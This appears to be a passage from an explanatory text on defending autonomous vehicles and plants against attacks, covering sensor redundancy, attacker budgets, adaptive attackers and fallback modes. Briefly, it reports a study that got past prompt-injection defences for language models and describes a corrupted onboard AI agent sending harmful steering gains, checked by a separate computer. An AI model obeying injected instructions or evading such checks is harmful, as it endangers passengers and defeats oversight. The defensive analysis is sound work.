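In the second case, the explanation with the fewest false sensors is that only sensor 3 is false. The system stays observable when any two sensors are removed, so the condition holds for s = 1 and the answer is correct. The efficient approximation gives the same result because, with three sensors of the same kind, it picks the middle reading.

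In the third case, the smallest explanation, that sensor 1 is false, is wrong. The controller steers left until the calculated position reaches zero, which puts the car 1 m left of the centre, outside its 0.9 m safe set. Correcting two false sensors would take five sensors of this kind.

The car could still detect that something is wrong, because sensor 1 disagrees with the other two. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) show in *On Redundant Observability* that a system can detect s false sensors only if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed, while correcting for them requires it to stay observable after any 2s are removed. With three position sensors, the car can therefore detect up to two false ones but correct for only one. A designer who expects one false sensor can let the car keep driving by majority vote. If two may be false, the car should stop whenever the sensors seriously disagree.

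An alarm that tolerates normal sensor noise also lets an attacker introduce small errors undetected. If each of three sensors can be off by 0.1 m in normal use, Lee and colleagues' alarm threshold is about 0.17 m from the average of the readings. If two readings are exact, an attacker could shift the third by up to 0.26 m without triggering the alarm, which would move the average by less than 0.09 m.

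The number s has to include everything one attacker can change at once. If the messages from two sensors pass through the same gateway, an attacker who controls it can falsify both. One lamp can make three identical cameras fail together, while an attacker would normally need separate equipment for a camera, a lidar and a radar. In a review of earlier research, Tsai and colleagues say that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against someone who knows and targets a particular sensor. Their claim is too strong for sensors of different kinds, but it is a fair warning about buying three of the same kind.

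### Giving the attacker a budget

Counting false sensors puts no limit on how large the false values are. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Linear Time-varying Systems with Adversaries*, do the opposite. They let the attacker disturb the system in any pattern but limit the total:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + D a(k)

‖a(0)‖² + ‖a(1)‖² + … + ‖a(T−1)‖² ≤ b

Here a(k) is the attacker's action at step k, D describes how it affects the system, and b is the budget for a plan of T steps. The controller has to keep the system in its safe set throughout and reach a target at the end. The method has three stages:

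1. Calculate every state to which the attacker could push the system at each step. For a linear system, these states form an ellipsoid around the path it would follow without an attack.
2. Shrink the safe set and the target by that amount.
3. Ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, for commands that keep the attack-free path inside the smaller sets.

If the solver finds such commands, they work against every attack within the budget. If it reports that there are none, no fixed sequence of commands can guarantee safety, so the designer knows to change the vehicle or the task instead of looking for a cleverer plan.

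Suppose a car starts in the lane centre and its position updates ten times a second according to x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + a(k), where x is the distance from the lane centre in metres, u is the control input and a is the attacker's input. If the squares of the attacker's inputs can sum to at most b, the attacker does the most damage by spreading this budget evenly over the steps, and can push the car at most √(kb) metres in k steps.

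| Budget b | Largest push in one second | Room left for the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 m | 0.58 m either side of the centre |
| 0.04 | 0.63 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.09 | 0.95 m | None, so no fixed plan is safe |

If the designer assumes a budget of 0.04 but the attacker has 0.16, the attacker can push the car about 0.13 m at every step. The car leaves the 0.9 m safe set at the eighth step, even if the plan was to stay exactly in the centre. The proof was correct, but only for the smaller budget. A designer who assumes 0.16 when the attacker has only 0.04 will conclude that no safe plan exists, and may slow the car down or abandon the design unnecessarily.

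"Impossible" here also applies only to controllers like Huang and colleagues', which fix their commands in advance and so can't react to an attack in progress. In the lane example, a controller that measured the true position at every step could cancel each push before the next one. An attacker with a budget of 0.09 could then move the car by at most 0.3 m. This defence needs accurate position readings, which an attacker with access to the sensors might falsify.

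Huang and colleagues tried the method on models of a helicopter and of a vehicle, described by four quantities, that had to avoid obstacles. A nine-step helicopter plan took 24.5 seconds to calculate and a 15-step plan took 159 seconds, too slow for planning in flight. For the vehicle, they searched for the largest budget at which a safe plan still existed. This budget ranged from 0 to 1.8 depending on the starting position, and was lowest near obstacles. An operator could use a map of these budgets to keep vehicles away from places where a weak attacker could cause a crash.

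The hardest part is choosing the budget, b. Huang and colleagues suggest that injecting false signals takes energy, and that attacks may be short because the operator will find and stop them. Energy is a reasonable limit for an attacker with a transmitter, but one who has broken into the software can inject a large false number as easily as a small one. The designer can get a more dependable limit from the car itself. If separate hardware prevents a false command from moving the car more than 0.05 m per step, the attacker can push it at most 0.5 m in a second, whatever their skill or funding. The budget then depends on whether the attacker can tamper with that hardware, which is easier to check than how much energy they have.

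### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence against attackers who don't know it is there, as the *AD²* study did with its detector. A detector that catches all of these attackers may still fail against one who designs an attack around it, as the fully informed attacker did in ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping simulation.

Tests of other AI systems show how large the difference can be. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 published defences they examined, although the designers had tried to test them against informed attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying malicious instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, while the original papers had mostly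 reported rates near zero. Neither study tested vehicles, and an attacker usually gets far fewer attempts at a moving car. The 2025 results are still a serious warning for anyone building a taxi whose AI agent reads text on signs.

Tsai and colleagues' review finds similar limits in vehicle perception. Training a model on altered images makes it more robust, but often only against particular attacks and with a lot of computation. Combining lidar with cameras works well in ordinary conditions but poorly when an attacker fools several sensors at once. Their anomaly detector caught an attack that blinded a depth camera, but blinding is an obvious disturbance, so this is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who keeps the images looking normal.

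Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The secret signal follows this rule because the defender can publish the whole method and still draw a new random number at every step. A defence that works only while its alarm threshold is unknown breaks the rule.

Tsai and colleagues also propose "shuffling", in which the car periodically changes its software, communication channels and settings. This helps only if the changes come faster than the attacker can learn. Every configuration also has to be safe, which greatly increases the amount of testing. Shuffling would not affect an attack that works on all the configurations.

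### Stopping safely or running by hand

If a detector misses an attack, it won't trigger a fallback that depends on it. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that critical systems should also tolerate undetected attacks, for example by continuing to run in a reduced but safe mode. They add that researchers have studied detection far more than what to do after an alarm.

In the defence designed by Lucia and colleagues, the system responds to an alarm by cutting the links between plant and controller and setting up new encrypted ones. The controller has already allowed for such a break, so the plant stays within its limits until the links return. The defence assumes that setting up new encryption takes no longer than breaking it. An attacker who is inside the controller, or who has stolen the password that opens the new links, will regain access as soon as they open.

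A taxi's usual fallback is to stop. A stopped taxi is fairly safe at the kerb but dangerous in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, so the fallback needs enough working sensors and steering to reach a safer place. If the attack has corrupted those too, the taxi can only brake where it is.

For a plant, the fallback is often manual control, and many operators don't know whether they could sustain it. Only 15% of respondents to the SANS *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report published on 17 November 2026 by the industry group Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 696 industrial security professionals took part in the survey. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

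The other 85% wouldn't necessarily fail, because the largest group had no answer. But 48 hours may not be long enough. In the survey, 31% of ransomware incidents caused eight to 30 days of downtime, and 11% caused one to three months. Respondents also detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, and staff can't respond to an attack by switching to manual control until they notice it.

Security chiefs were more confident. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that all those who answered a separate survey expected production to continue if attackers took over the office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS didn't say how many security chiefs replied, so the gap in confidence may be smaller than it looks. But only 14% of the security chiefs reported routine technical tests, and only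 58% said their exercises had to include the plant managers and operators who would do the manual work. Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, comments that an assumption doesn't count as a capability if it hasn't been tested.

Among organisations that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are estimates, not measured recoveries, and well-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster. The exact percentages also call for some caution because SANS sells training and seven security companies sponsored the survey, but their interest in the subject hardly explains why 40% didn't know.

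### Three defences for one taxi

The driverless taxi needs a different defence for each attacker. The costs, delays and alarm rates below are plausible judgements about a composite vehicle.

**A remote intruder** takes over a remote-assistance account and sends false guidance. The intruder has no keys for the car's internal network and can't affect its sensors. The operator lets each account help only a few cars at a time and accepts only a short list of answers, such as "pass on the left". The car's planner checks each answer against what its sensors detect, and a second employee must approve anything unusual. If the operator blocks the account, the car ignores the guidance and carries on with its own software.

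Most of the cost is servers and staff, so each extra car adds little. Checking a message takes well under a millisecond, but waiting for a second employee might hold up the taxi for ten seconds. False alarms should be rare, because a genuine message fails the check only if there is a fault such as an expired key.

**A roadside spoofer** has a lamp, a laser or a printed sign but no access to the network. The designer assumes this attacker can fool one kind of sensor at a time, so the taxi compares where its cameras, lidar and radar place nearby objects and drives on if two of the three agree. If all three disagree, it slows down and pulls over.

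Here the cost is extra sensors in each vehicle. At $1,000 per car, they would come to $4 million for a fleet of 4,000, though a robotaxi that already carries all three kinds would avoid most of that cost. The delay is also longer, because sensors disagree briefly in normal driving and the car shouldn't react to a single mismatch. Suppose the car compares its sensors ten times a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false disagreement each time.

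| Disagreements in a row before the car reacts | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | False alarms in one car | False alarms in 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | Every 100 seconds | 40 a second |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | Every 28 hours | Every 25 seconds |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | Every 3 years | Every 7 hours |

The last two columns assume constant driving and independent errors. Low sun can dazzle a camera for several seconds, so the real rate would be higher, and waiting for a third disagreement would help less than the table shows.

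**A corrupted onboard AI agent** holds a valid key and sends harmful steering gains. The designer assumes that the sensors haven't been compromised and that the agent can't alter the rest of the software. A separate computer tests every gain before use, limits how much each gain can change in one update, and enforces a maximum steering rate that the agent can't change. In Eslami and Yu's example, a limit of 10 on the largest growth would have rejected the malicious gain while still allowing useful changes. An emergency brake that measures the distance ahead also works independently of the agent.

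The second computer adds some cost to every car, and engineers have to work out safe limits for different speeds and road surfaces. The test adds almost no delay, because the agent sends new gains only once a second. The test will sometimes reject a good gain, but the car then keeps its previous one and the passenger probably won't notice.

| | Remote intruder | Roadside spoofer | Corrupted agent |
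|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Servers and staff, shared by the fleet | Sensors in every car | A second computer in every car, and testing |
| Delay | Under a millisecond, or about 10 seconds with human approval | About 0.3 seconds | Negligible |
| False alarms | Rare | Most frequent, especially in glare or heavy rain | Some good gains rejected |
| Effect of a false alarm | Car waits or continues without guidance | Car slows down or pulls over | Car keeps its previous gain |
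| Attack still possible | Lamp aimed at the cameras | False guidance | Several sensors spoofed together |

An operator can't simply combine the three defences, because a defence against one attacker may help another. If the taxi stopped whenever it lost contact with the remote staff, someone at the roadside could halt it with a radio jammer. If it stopped whenever its sensors disagreed, a London taxi driver who wanted a traffic jam could cause one with a lamp. The fallback should therefore be as mild as the danger allows, such as slowing down or ignoring one sensor, with a full stop only when nothing else is safe.

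The defence against the remote intruder should probably be built first, because a stolen account could affect far more taxis than a lamp could, and limiting what each account can do costs little per car.
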